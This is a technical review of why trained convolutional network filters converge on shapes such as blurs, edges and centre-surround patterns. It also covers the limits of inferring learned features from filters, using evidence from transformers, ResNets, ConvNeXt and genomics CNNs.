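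In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) propose more broadly that networks of the same design, trained on different tasks, have weights that lie close to a few shared directions in each layer. Most of their evidence comes from transformers, but they also tested convolutional networks. When they projected the weights of five ResNet-50 classifiers onto shared directions, average accuracy fell from 90.89% to 87.58%. The drop was 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly ten on Oxford Pets.

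Some of these five networks were fine-tuned, so they may have inherited similar weights from a common ancestor. A second test avoids this problem by using nine ResNet-50s trained from scratch on different datasets. Their average accuracy fell from 81.00% to 77.91%. The strength of this evidence depends on how many directions the projection keeps, since keeping nearly all of them would preserve any network. Kaushik and colleagues compare only networks of the same design and don't analyse filter shapes, so their result doesn't explain why ConvNeXt and HorNet have similar filters.

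### How images make filters smooth

Filters may become smooth because of how networks train. At each training step, the change to a filter is a weighted sum of the input patches it has just processed, with the error signals from the layers above as the weights. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the patches are smooth, and sums of them tend to be smooth too. The random noise a filter starts with is not smooth, but it matters less as the updates add up.

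Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, worked out this effect for a simple linear network. They describe a first layer by its energy profile, which measures how strongly the filters respond, on average, to each principal component of the image patches. If λ is the typical strength of a component in the images, η is the size of the training steps and t is their number, the response to that component is proportional to

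(1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ

In photographs, broad patterns are strong and fine detail is weak. With strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, and η = 0.005, the formula gives these responses relative to the largest in each row:

| Training steps | Broad pattern (λ = 10) | Medium (λ = 1) | Fine detail (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

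The filters first learn the strongest patterns. With unlimited training, they would respond to each pattern in inverse proportion to its strength, which would cancel the correlations between pixels (whitening). If training stops between these two points, the filters respond best to medium-sized patterns, as first-layer filters usually do.

The formula assumes that the class labels are uncorrelated with each individual component, and Chowers and Weiss found that these correlations are close to zero in CIFAR-10 and in ten ImageNet classes. The formula's profiles correlated with those of trained networks at 0.90 for ImageNet, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA, a set of photographs of faces. The fit is this close partly because the researchers chose t to match each network.

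Their experiments also give good reasons to doubt that networks learn these filters because the task requires them. The profiles of VGG networks trained on random labels had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the profiles of those trained on the true labels. Freezing the first layer at its random starting weights hardly changed the accuracy of deep networks. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had already proved, in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), that training on random labels aligns the principal components of the weights with those of the data.

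Chowers and Weiss then strengthened one component in every CIFAR-10 image, and the learned profile changed as the formula predicted. In another experiment, they sorted the images into ten classes by the strength of one component, and the correlation between the profiles for true and random labels fell to about zero. The task can therefore shape the first layer, but ordinary object labels do so only weakly.

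However, an energy profile doesn't determine the filters' shapes. Chowers and Weiss point out that mixing the filters with one another by a rotation leaves the profile unchanged. A set of neat Gabor filters can therefore have the same profile as a set of irregular ones.

### Sparse coding and localised filters

The other long-standing explanation based on images does predict shapes. In 1996, Olshausen and Field showed that an algorithm could learn filters like those in the visual cortex from photographs alone, without labels or a classifier. Their method, sparse coding, rebuilds each image patch I as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ. It looks for patterns that minimise

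‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + β Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many patterns at once. S grows with the size of a coefficient, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Photographs are full of edges, and a short, striped pattern at the right place and angle can represent much of an edge with a single coefficient. The result is a set of localised patterns much like Gabor filters. Principal components of the same patches are waves that extend across the whole patch, so correlations between pairs of pixels are not enough to explain why the patterns are localised.

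Sparse coding shows what structure photographs contain, but not why a classifier, which has no such penalty, would learn it. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) examined this question by training a network with 100 hidden units to separate two classes of artificial 28×28 images. Brightness varied over shorter distances in one class than in the other. Each hidden unit received all 784 pixels, so the design did not favour small filters.

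One version of the images had sharp edges. In the other, the control, the pixels followed a Gaussian distribution with exactly the same correlations, so the images looked blurry. Ingrosso and Goldt measured how localised each unit's weights were by

Σ w⁴ / (Σ w²)²

The measure of localisation is 1 if a single weight is non-zero and 1/784 if all weights are the same size. With sharp-edged images, about half the units became localised, and the others developed wave-like patterns across the whole image. With the Gaussian images, no unit became localised, although the network was almost as accurate.

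Smoothness can't explain this difference, because the two sets of images have the same correlations. The localised weights also resembled the filters of a small convolutional network trained on a one-dimensional version of the task. Those filters kept about the same shape at widths from 9 to 59 pixels. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) derives equations for how a single unit learns in this kind of setting, and confirms that localisation can arise without any term that rewards sparse or efficient responses.

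The experiment used artificial images and its main network was not convolutional, so the result can't be applied directly to ConvNeXt. A 3×3 filter is confined to a tiny area from the start, so the experiment is most relevant to larger filters, where it could explain why most of the weight collects in a few neighbouring cells.

### Structure in trained filters beyond smoothness

Trockman and colleagues found that the correlation between two weights in the large depthwise filters of ConvMixer and ConvNeXt depends somewhat on their position in the filter as well as on the distance between them. If the filters were merely smooth, it would depend only on distance. Weights near the centre vary more than those near the border. Each weight is positively correlated with its neighbours, as in any smooth filter, but is also negatively associated with the centre of the grid, wherever the weight lies.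 Filters with opposite signs in the centre and the surround would produce this negative association.

Trockman and colleagues turned these observations into a recipe for starting weights. Their covariance matrix combines a positive Gaussian bump that moves with each weight, a fixed negative bump at the centre, and a mask that reduces variance towards the border. The bumps widen with depth. The recipe produced the smooth noise for their tests with frozen filters, but it also affected networks whose filters then trained normally. These are the ImageNet accuracies, using the better of two settings:

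| Network | Epochs | Usual random start | Structured start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer-512, 12 layers | 50 | 67.03% | 67.41% |
| ConvMixer-512, 32 layers | 50 | 65.00% | 68.84% |
| ConvNeXt Atto | 50 | 69.96% | 68.06% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 50 | 75.99% | 77.11% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 150 | 79.74% | 79.81% |

The gain for ConvNeXt Tiny nearly disappeared with longer training, so the structured start may mainly save the training time needed to form such filters. In the small ConvNeXt Atto, the structured start lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it also worked poorly for 3×3 filters, which did better when initialized with noise that had the correlations of trained filters.

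The covariances also transferred between networks. On CIFAR-10, a ConvMixer with 256 channels per layer did better when its starting filters had the covariances of a trained 32-channel network than when they had those of a trained network its own size. This transfer is better evidence of shared structure than similar principal components are, because the covariances include features that smoothness alone doesn't predict.

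Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, propose a rule for where the covariances come from. For each patch that enters a layer, they calculate the gradient of the network's output, which measures how much the output would change if each value in the patch changed slightly. They multiply this gradient by itself to form a matrix and average the matrices over all patches. If W contains the layer's units, one per row, the proposed rule is

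WᵀW ∝ average of (gradient × gradientᵀ)

Filters give the most weight to the parts of a patch that most affect the output. Beaglehole and colleagues found that the correlation between this weight and the effect on the output was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG-13, and in most other cases. They also proved the rule for a single training step from zero weights, under some simplifying assumptions.

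Part of this agreement follows from the chain rule. Each gradient is Wᵀ multiplied by the gradient at the layer's output, so the right-hand side has the form WᵀKW. If K were a multiple of the identity matrix, the two sides would match perfectly whatever the filters looked like. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore less impressive than it seems, though the chain rule can't be the whole explanation, because correlations were lower before training.

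Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Beaglehole and colleagues used kernel machines instead of a trained neural network. A kernel machine classifies an image by its similarity to the training images. After fitting one, they calculated the averaged gradient matrix, used it to reweight the pixels within each patch, and fitted the machine again. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the main patterns in the matrix resembled edge detectors and also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs.

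The benefit varied by dataset. On SVHN, learning one layer of features in this way raised accuracy from 81.38% to 85.02%, and learning several layers raised it to 87.28%. A small convolutional network reached 84.48%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 67.74% to 67.97%, and on CIFAR-100 it did not change.

Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that edge detectors come from the nature of the task rather than from particular architectures. Their experiment rules out any explanation that requires layers of trained filters. But the kernels compare images patch by patch, so they share the most important assumption of a convolutional network. Given the results with random labels, "the nature of the images" may be more accurate than "the nature of the task".

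### Gaussian derivatives from axioms

Scale-space theory starts from a list of properties that a good visual system should have and derives the filters that have them. Lindeberg and colleagues trace this approach to work by Iijima in 1962 and Koenderink in 1984. A typical requirement is that blurring an image twice should be equivalent to blurring it once by a larger amount with the same kind of filter. A flat average doesn't meet this requirement, because applying (1, 1, 1) twice gives (1, 2, 3, 2, 1), which is not flat. Two Gaussian blurs are equivalent to a single Gaussian blur whose variance is the sum of their variances. This requirement and others, such as treating all positions alike and not creating new detail by blurring, together single out the Gaussian and its derivatives.

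The theory explains why Gaussian derivatives are sensible filters. It would explain why networks learn them only if training favoured the properties on the list, and no part of the usual training objective requires those properties. The axioms also apply most directly to a filter that acts on the image itself. Lindeberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had previously derived a need for Gaussian derivatives in a network's higher layers. Their models of the eight extracted filters show only a resemblance to Gaussian derivatives in those layers.

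For small filters, the resemblance can't settle why the same shapes recur. The smoothness calculation gives a 3×3 edge component with rows (1, 0, −1), (1.19, 0, −1.19) and (1, 0, −1). Its cosine similarity to the Gaussian derivative in the introduction is 0.97, so it would be hard to tell from a survey of noisy 3×3 filters which of the two they match.

Good performance with Gaussian derivatives does not show that training must lead to them. In *Fully Trainable Gaussian Derivative Convolutional Layer*, Penaud--Polge, Velasco-Forero and Angulo (2022) built small networks whose filters were weighted sums of Gaussian derivatives with trainable positions, widths and angles. On Fashion-MNIST, one reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for a similar network with ordinary 3×3 filters. When outlining cell nuclei, such a network scored 94.4% with about a quarter of the parameters of an ordinary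 network, which scored 94.7%. Gaussian derivatives were evidently sufficient for these tasks. But each filter could combine many shifted and rotated derivatives, so it could take a much wider range of shapes than any single derivative.

### Stride and downsampling

Network design offers the most specific predictions, because it concerns particular layers. Many networks shrink their feature maps with a stride of 2, which keeps only every second position and can badly distort fine detail. For example, sampling every second pixel of the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives either all zeros or all ones, depending on where the sampling starts. If the row is first averaged with the weights ¼, ½, ¼, every value becomes 0.5, so the starting point no longer matters. Signal-processing engineers have long used such low-pass filters to remove fine detail before sampling.

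Networks seem to learn this remedy. In *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) inspected filters from several designs, including ShuffleNetV2, the EfficientNets and three versions of MobileNet. They found that filters in strided depthwise layers were usually close to Gaussian blurs. The effect was less clear in standard convolutions, where each unit had one or more blur-like filters.

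Blurs were also common in the last depthwise layers. Zhang and colleagues link this to the averaging over the whole image that follows. In the middle of the networks, many filters had one large weight in the centre and so passed their input on almost unchanged. Edge filters became less common with depth. These observations come from looking at pictures of filters, so they don't give the share of each type.

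Zhang and colleagues then designed a small network and gave its downsampling layers fixed Gaussian filters. It reached 68.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.6% when those filters were trainable. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the result confirms that a blur is enough for these layers. Also replacing all the other depthwise filters with six fixed edge detectors and two Gaussians lowered accuracy to 66.2%.

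Stride can't explain every blur. ConvNeXt shrinks its feature maps in separate layers, so its depthwise filters all have a stride of 1, yet a small blob was the closest of the eight shapes for 63% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. Stride can influence which shapes dominate a layer, and perhaps where they sit in the grid, as with the off-centre squares in EfficientNet-B4, but something else must explain why blobs and edges appear in so many designs.

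### The retina and the visual cortex

In *Neural Echos*, Babaiee and colleagues write that depthwise filters are "effectively replicating" the receptive fields of the mammalian retina. They mean those of retinal ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain. An on-centre cell fires strongly when light falls on the centre of its receptive field, weakly when the light also covers the surround, and not at all when the light is uniform. An off-centre cell fires strongly when light falls on the surround but not the centre.

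The similarity comes partly from the method. Min-max scaling discards a filter's zero level, so a plain blur can look like an on-centre filter. Of the two, only the on-centre filter cancels uniform light, the property that makes a ganglion cell's response distinctive.

Depthwise filters also differ from ganglion cells in that they act on feature maps at every depth of the network, rather than on patterns of light in the eye. On-centre and off-centre cells form separate pathways with different anatomy, but in a network with batch normalisation, changing the sign of the gain makes the two kinds of filter interchangeable. The retina's wiring came from evolution and development rather than gradient descent on labelled photographs.

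A shared cause is a more plausible explanation than a shared mechanism for the similar filters in eyes and trained networks. Neuroscientists have argued since Barlow's work that early vision removes redundancy, which exists because neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. Chowers and Weiss found a similar effect in trained networks. In their images, colour values ten pixels apart had a correlation above 0.5. Random filters left it almost unchanged, while trained first-layer filters reduced it to about 0.2. If an eye and a network both reduce these correlations, they could develop similar filters through different mechanisms. Bertoni and colleagues' centre-surround filter, the best match to the retina, is consistent with this account because it was in a first layer, where it acted on pixels.

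*On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* reports that adding fixed, biologically inspired on-centre and off-centre filters to a small network raised its accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 40.8% to 44.4%, averaged over six runs. A network with the same layout but without those filters reached 41.3%, so most of the gain came from the filters. The researchers chose the filters' shapes in advance, however, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training would find them.

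### Experiments that separate the explanations

Most of the controlled evidence concerns first layers or simplified networks, while the claims about universal shapes mainly concern deep depthwise layers. The most useful next step would be to train a network such as ConvNeXt under altered conditions and sort its filters in the usual way:

| Change | Suspected cause | Expected effect if the cause is right |
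|---|---|---|
| Replace the images with Gaussian noise that has the same correlations | sharp edges and other structure beyond correlations | filters stay smooth but become less localised |
| Rearrange the pixels of every image in the same random order | similarity of neighbouring pixels | filters lose their smoothness |
| Move the stride to another layer | downsampling | blurs become more common in that layer |
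| Replace the final averaging with a layer that keeps positions | averaging over the image | blurs become less common in the last layers |

Gaussian images contain no objects, so the first experiment would change the task as well as the images. Giving random labels to both the photographs and the Gaussian images would avoid this, but the networks would then have to memorise their training data. Scale-space theory predicts no change in the first two experiments, because its axioms don't refer to the images. If the filters did change, the axioms could still describe good filters for photographs, but they would not explain why networks learn those filters.

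The fractal-trained networks in CNN Filter DB are the nearest existing case, but they can't show which property of the images matters, because fractals differ from photographs in many ways at once.

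## What filter shapes show about learned features, and what they leave open

Even a full explanation of why filters have certain shapes would not show what a network detects with them, because that also depends on what each channel contains.

### The same filter on two channels

Suppose a photograph shows, from left to right, a dark wall, a light wall and a dog whose fur is as light as the wall. One channel measures brightness and another responds to fur. Both pass through the edge filter from the introduction:

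```
brightness     output         fur            output

0 0 1 1 1 1    3 3 0 0        0 0 0 0 1 1    0 0 3 3
0 0 1 1 1 1                   0 0 0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1 1 1                   0 0 0 0 1 1
```

The first output marks where the wall gets lighter, and the second marks the edge of the dog, where the brightness doesn't change. A survey would still put both filters in the same family. Filters from different families can also do similar jobs. On the fur channel, a small blob and a sharpening filter would both respond mainly where there is fur, differing only in how sharply they show its outline.

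In a depthwise-separable network, most of the weights determine what the channels contain. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has four stages of blocks, and each block has one depthwise layer and two pointwise layers. The first pointwise layer expands the block's C channels to 4C, and the second reduces them to C again, so together they have 8C² weights:

| Stage | Blocks | Channels | Depthwise filters | Depthwise weights | Pointwise weights |
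|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 96 | 288 | 14,112 | 221,184 |
| 2 | 3 | 192 | 576 | 28,224 | 884,736 |
| 3 | 9 | 384 | 3,456 | 169,344 | 10,616,832 |
| 4 | 3 | 768 | 2,304 | 112,896 | 14,155,776 |
| Total | 18 | – | 6,624 | 324,576 | 25,878,528 |

The depthwise filters hold about 1.2% of the network's 28 million weights. Within the blocks, their share falls from 6% in the first stage to 0.8% in the last, so a survey of these filters covers the smallest share of the weights in the stage where the features are likely to be most complex. These few weights can still be essential, since the network's accuracy fell to chance when eight random patterns replaced its filters.

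### Identical filters with different channel weights

To separate the spatial filters from the weights that mix channels, Guth and Ménard trained VGG-type networks in which every channel passed through the same ten frozen filters. Five were the leading principal components of trained filters, and the other five were the negatives of those components. Only the pointwise layers could learn, so the trained networks could differ only in how they mixed channels.

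Channel weights are harder to compare than filters, because channel order is arbitrary and a feature may occupy one channel in one network and several in another. To compare two networks, Guth and Ménard therefore ran both on the same images, found the rotation that best aligned their activations, and applied it to the next layer's weights. Comparing weights therefore requires images when the comparison includes channels.

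The similarity score runs from 0, for randomly rotated weights, to 1, the highest score expected with a limited number of units. Two networks trained on the true ImageNet labels from different starting weights were very similar. Two networks trained on different sets of random labels were also similar up to the fifth layer. But a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2.

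These networks had identical spatial filters, so a survey of those filters would have shown no difference between the networks. Even when filters are trained, their principal components are similar whether the labels are true or random. The networks with random labels trained for four times as long, which may explain part of the gap in channel weights.

In networks trained with true labels, the channel weights were also similar across different sets of photographs, though less so in deeper layers. This is some evidence of shared channel mixing, but it required a separate measurement.

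Successful filter transfers don't show that two networks learned the same features. When Babaiee and colleagues moved depthwise filters to a new network, they trained its pointwise layers from scratch, so the network could use the same filters for different features.

### Matching units by their responses

A more direct way to look for shared features is to compare how units respond to images. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks much like AlexNet on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. The networks had almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each unit's activations and those of every unit in the same layer of another network. For one pair of networks, these shares of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5:

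| Convolutional layer | Units without a counterpart |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient threshold for calling two units counterparts, because one unit then explains only a quarter of the variance in the other. First layers look alike in nearly every network, yet about one in six first-layer units had no counterpart. Two networks can both learn Gabor filters but with different angles, spacings or colours.

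Some units had nearly perfect counterparts in the other network, while others corresponded to small groups of units. Li and colleagues could predict a first-layer unit fairly well from an average of 4.7 units in the other network, and a second-layer unit from 2.5. Some groups also matched each other, such as four units in each network that together covered a similar range of patterns. If one network uses six units for faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching leaves one unit unmatched even though both networks represent faces. From the third layer on, predictions were poor even when they could use every unit. The features in those layers may have differed, or the method may have failed to find the relationship.

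Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, repeated this kind of comparison with ResNets and VGG networks. They also tested whether individual units matter by randomly rotating one network's activations, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. If the original units were arbitrary, the rotation would not change how well the two networks' units matched. In ResNet-18, layer matching scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. Separately trained convolutional networks are therefore similar to some extent in their individual units, as well as in the information in a whole layer.

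Vision transformers showed no such agreement, since rotation left their scores about the same. The difference may arise because ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes individual channels different from arbitrary mixtures of channels. A depthwise convolution also has this effect when the channels have different filters. Kapoor and colleagues included no depthwise-separable networks, so it is unclear whether ConvNeXt networks agree more closely on their units.

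Agreement between networks was again strongest in early layers. On 17 sets of altered or unusual images, early layers agreed about as well as they had on ordinary photographs, but deeper layers agreed less. Two networks that appear to share features on ordinary photographs can therefore respond differently to other images.

Most of the agreement appeared during the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that it comes mainly from the images and the architecture rather than from the final solution to the task. But the network sees about 1.2 million labelled images in one epoch of ImageNet, so the labels could have contributed too. Guth and Ménard's results suggest that labels do affect how a network mixes channels. Training with random labels and measuring agreement several times within the first epoch would help show whether labels contribute to the agreement.

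### Curve detectors and the universality claim

Two units can have correlated responses even if they detect different things. Olah and colleagues point out that a fur detector and a dog-body detector would often be active together. In *Zoom In*, they nevertheless proposed that similar features and circuits (sets of features and the weights that connect them) form across models and tasks, a claim they call universality.

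Their main examples are curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, both of which they found in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. They also saw some of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said that a proper test would require characterising a feature carefully in many networks, then showing that similar weights produce it in each.

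In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out InceptionV1's curve-detection algorithm from its weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network. This is strong evidence about how InceptionV1 detects curves. To show that the circuit is universal, researchers would need to find the same algorithm in other architectures.

More recent studies compare features across many units at once. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained a single sparse autoencoder on the final-layer activations of DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. The features it extracted from any one network had to reconstruct the activations of all three. The paper found shared features for colours, curves, animal haunches and crowds of faces, and some features specific to DinoV2.

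All three networks are vision transformers, which have no depthwise filters, so features such as curves can recur without the filter shapes the surveys describe. However, the training method rewards features that work for all three networks, so it is better at finding shared features than at measuring how much of each network they cover.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured this for 162 models, 99 of them convolutional. They recorded how similar each model's activations were for every pair among 22,248 object photographs. They broke down each model's similarities into 50 dimensions, each a list of how strongly every photograph contributes to it. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its best one-to-one matches in the other models, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

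The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even the highest was well below the practical maximum of about 0.84, the typical score for repeated runs on the same model. People who looked at the photographs behind each dimension could usually name a common object or concept for the most universal ones, but they found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal ones. The less universal dimensions were still as important as the universal ones, measured by their contribution to a model's similarity structure. Thasarathan and colleagues, in contrast, found that more universal features were also more important, but they measured importance differently and in only three models.

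Among 64 models trained on ImageNet-1k, architecture had no statistically significant effect on universality, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a moderate effect. The training task mattered more in a group of ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks, from removing noise to recognising objects. Their average universality scores were low, between 0.05 and 0.12 depending on the type of task, and were highest for object or scene recognition. Comparing these networks' filters would be a good test of whether similar shapes can accompany different features.

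Agreement between models can also reflect shared categories more than shared features. *Dogs aren’t Cars* shows this for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between networks. If the images cover many categories, two networks can score highly because both separate dogs from cars, even if they differ in which dogs they represent as similar. Mahner and colleagues use a different measure, but their universality scores were also higher for dimensions that grouped objects more consistently by category (a correlation of 0.63).

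Similar final features can also come from different intermediate steps. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) gives the example of sorting objects by shape and colour. One network could sort by shape first and another by colour first, and both would end with the same groups.

### How pooling makes filters readable

Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, studied a problem where they knew in advance which features a network should learn, which nobody knows for photographs. Their networks read DNA as a row of letters, with one input channel each for A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short DNA patterns called motifs. Koo and Eddy planted the motifs of 12 transcription factors in 25,000 artificial sequences and trained networks to identify which motifs each sequence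 contained.

Each network had 30 first-layer filters, 19 letters wide. Koo and Eddy varied the max pooling that followed, which keeps only the largest value in each window and discards its exact position. They adjusted the pooling after the second layer so that every network's final feature maps had the same size. In the table, a performance of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| First pooling window | Performance (AUC) | First-layer filters that match a planted motif |
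|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 97.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.0% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 92.0% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.0% |

Networks with almost no recognisable motifs in their first layer performed about as well as networks full of them. Suppose one filter detects CAC and another detects GTG. With little pooling, the second layer can still distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC because the order of the fragments is preserved. With a pooling window of 25, both fragments usually fall into the same window and their order is lost, so the first layer has to detect the whole motif.

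Further tests support this explanation. Without pooling after the first layer, 84.7% of second-layer filters matched a planted motif, so the network had assembled the motifs there. In another test, Koo and Eddy kept the small pooling window of 2 but made the second-layer filters one position wide, so they could not join neighbouring fragments. The share of first-layer filters that matched a planted motif then rose from 0.7% to 74.7%.

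The effect also appeared in real DNA, where learning whole motifs slightly reduced performance, from 0.918 without pooling after the first layer to 0.903 with a pooling window of 25. Increasing the number of first-layer filters from 30 to 120 raised performance with pooling to 0.920. Koo and Eddy also report that the extra filters increased the share of matches, but their figures are identical to those for the artificial sequences, including the error margins, so they are probably a copying error.

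Their results also show that matching filters to a list of known patterns can mislead. Without pooling, 24% of first-layer filters matched some motif in a large database, but only 0.7% matched one that was in the data. A template match in an image network could be just as misleading about what the network needs to detect.

An image network can likewise spread a pattern over several layers. AlexNet's 11×11 filters can each hold several stripes, while a network with only 3×3 filters has to combine layers to detect the same pattern. A survey of single filters would find the stripes only in AlexNet, even if both networks detect them equally well. The genomics results show that an architecture can produce readable filters without any gain in performance, though they can't show how often image networks spread patterns over layers.

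### Tracing weights from one feature to another

To connect a filter's shape to its function, a researcher has to follow the weights on both sides of it. Let i be one of the 4C hidden units in a ConvNeXt block, and j a hidden unit in the next block. If R is the weight from i to channel c, K is the next block's depthwise filter for that channel, and Q is the weight from the channel to j, the effective filter from i to j is

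Σ Q_jc · K_c · R_ci

where the sum runs over all channels c. For example, suppose that unit i feeds two channels with a weight of 1 each. One channel has a horizontal difference filter and the other a vertical one:

```
channel 1     channel 2     added         subtracted

 0  0  0       0 -1  0       0 -1  0       0  1  0
-1  0  1       0  0  0      -1  0  1      -1  0  1
 0  0  0       0  1  0       0  1  0       0 -1  0
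```

A unit that adds the two channels detects an edge along one diagonal, and a unit that subtracts the second from the first detects an edge along the other. Neither diagonal filter appears among the network's depthwise filters. Real effective filters can combine up to 768 channels, so they can be far more varied than the eight shapes.

The formula is approximate because it ignores the normalisation steps, whose effect varies between images. The shortcuts also carry the output of much earlier blocks to unit j, so each of those blocks needs its own effective filter. Olah and colleagues made a similar approximation in InceptionV1, multiplying 1×1 weights by the 5×5 weights that follow and ignoring the ReLU between them. This calculation gives the curved arrangement of weights in InceptionV1's curve detectors.

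### Units with several meanings

An effective filter is informative only if the researcher knows what the units at both ends detect. Many units have no single meaning, and Olah and colleagues call these polysemantic. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and images generated to activate it contain all three, with no sign of a shared feature. If two connected units have five meanings each, the filter between them could stand for 25 different relationships.

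"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that networks combine unrelated features in the same units so that they need fewer units. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can usually separate the two features.

A channel can carry more than one feature, and a depthwise filter treats them all alike. If a channel carries both dogs and cars, a blur filter blurs both, even if blurring helps only one of them. The filter's shape may then be a compromise between them. Sparse autoencoders can separate the features, as they did for some of InceptionV1's units. A researcher can then calculate effective filters between features instead of units, using the same formula with each feature's direction in place of a unit's weights.

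### Removing filters to test an explanation

Tracing weights produces a hypothesis about what a filter does. Ablation tests it by removing part of the network and measuring what changes. If a filter helps detect the outlines of furry animals, removing it should reduce accuracy on dog breeds more than on cars. Removing other filters with similar activity provides a control.

Two kinds of ablation test different things about a depthwise filter. Replacing the filter's output with its average value tests whether the network uses that output, while the channel itself still reaches later blocks through the shortcut. Replacing an edge filter with a blob of similar strength tests whether the filter's shape matters, since the network still receives a signal from the same channel. The other weights must stay fixed in both cases, because retraining would let the network adapt to the change.

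A filter may be useful even if removing it has little effect, because other filters may do the same job. Removing groups of similar filters can reveal this redundancy. A large effect confirms an explanation of the filter only if the network makes the errors that the explanation predicted. Olah and colleagues likewise propose that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

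### Claims and the evidence they need

The amount of evidence a survey needs depends on what it claims. None of these four claims follows from the one above it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes recur | the same shapes in independently trained networks of several designs, more often than in equally smooth noise | a pooled count dominated by large or related networks, or similar principal components |
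| Filters are interchangeable | accuracy that survives a swap, compared with self-transfer and with smooth random filters | similar shapes, or good accuracy after retraining without these controls |
| Networks share features | units or features with matching responses on varied images, including unusual ones, and similar effects when removed | similar filters, or agreement only on object categories |
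| Researchers understand the network | a description of its features and effective weights that predicts the results of ablations and covers most of its behaviour | a label for most filters, or a few well-explained circuits |
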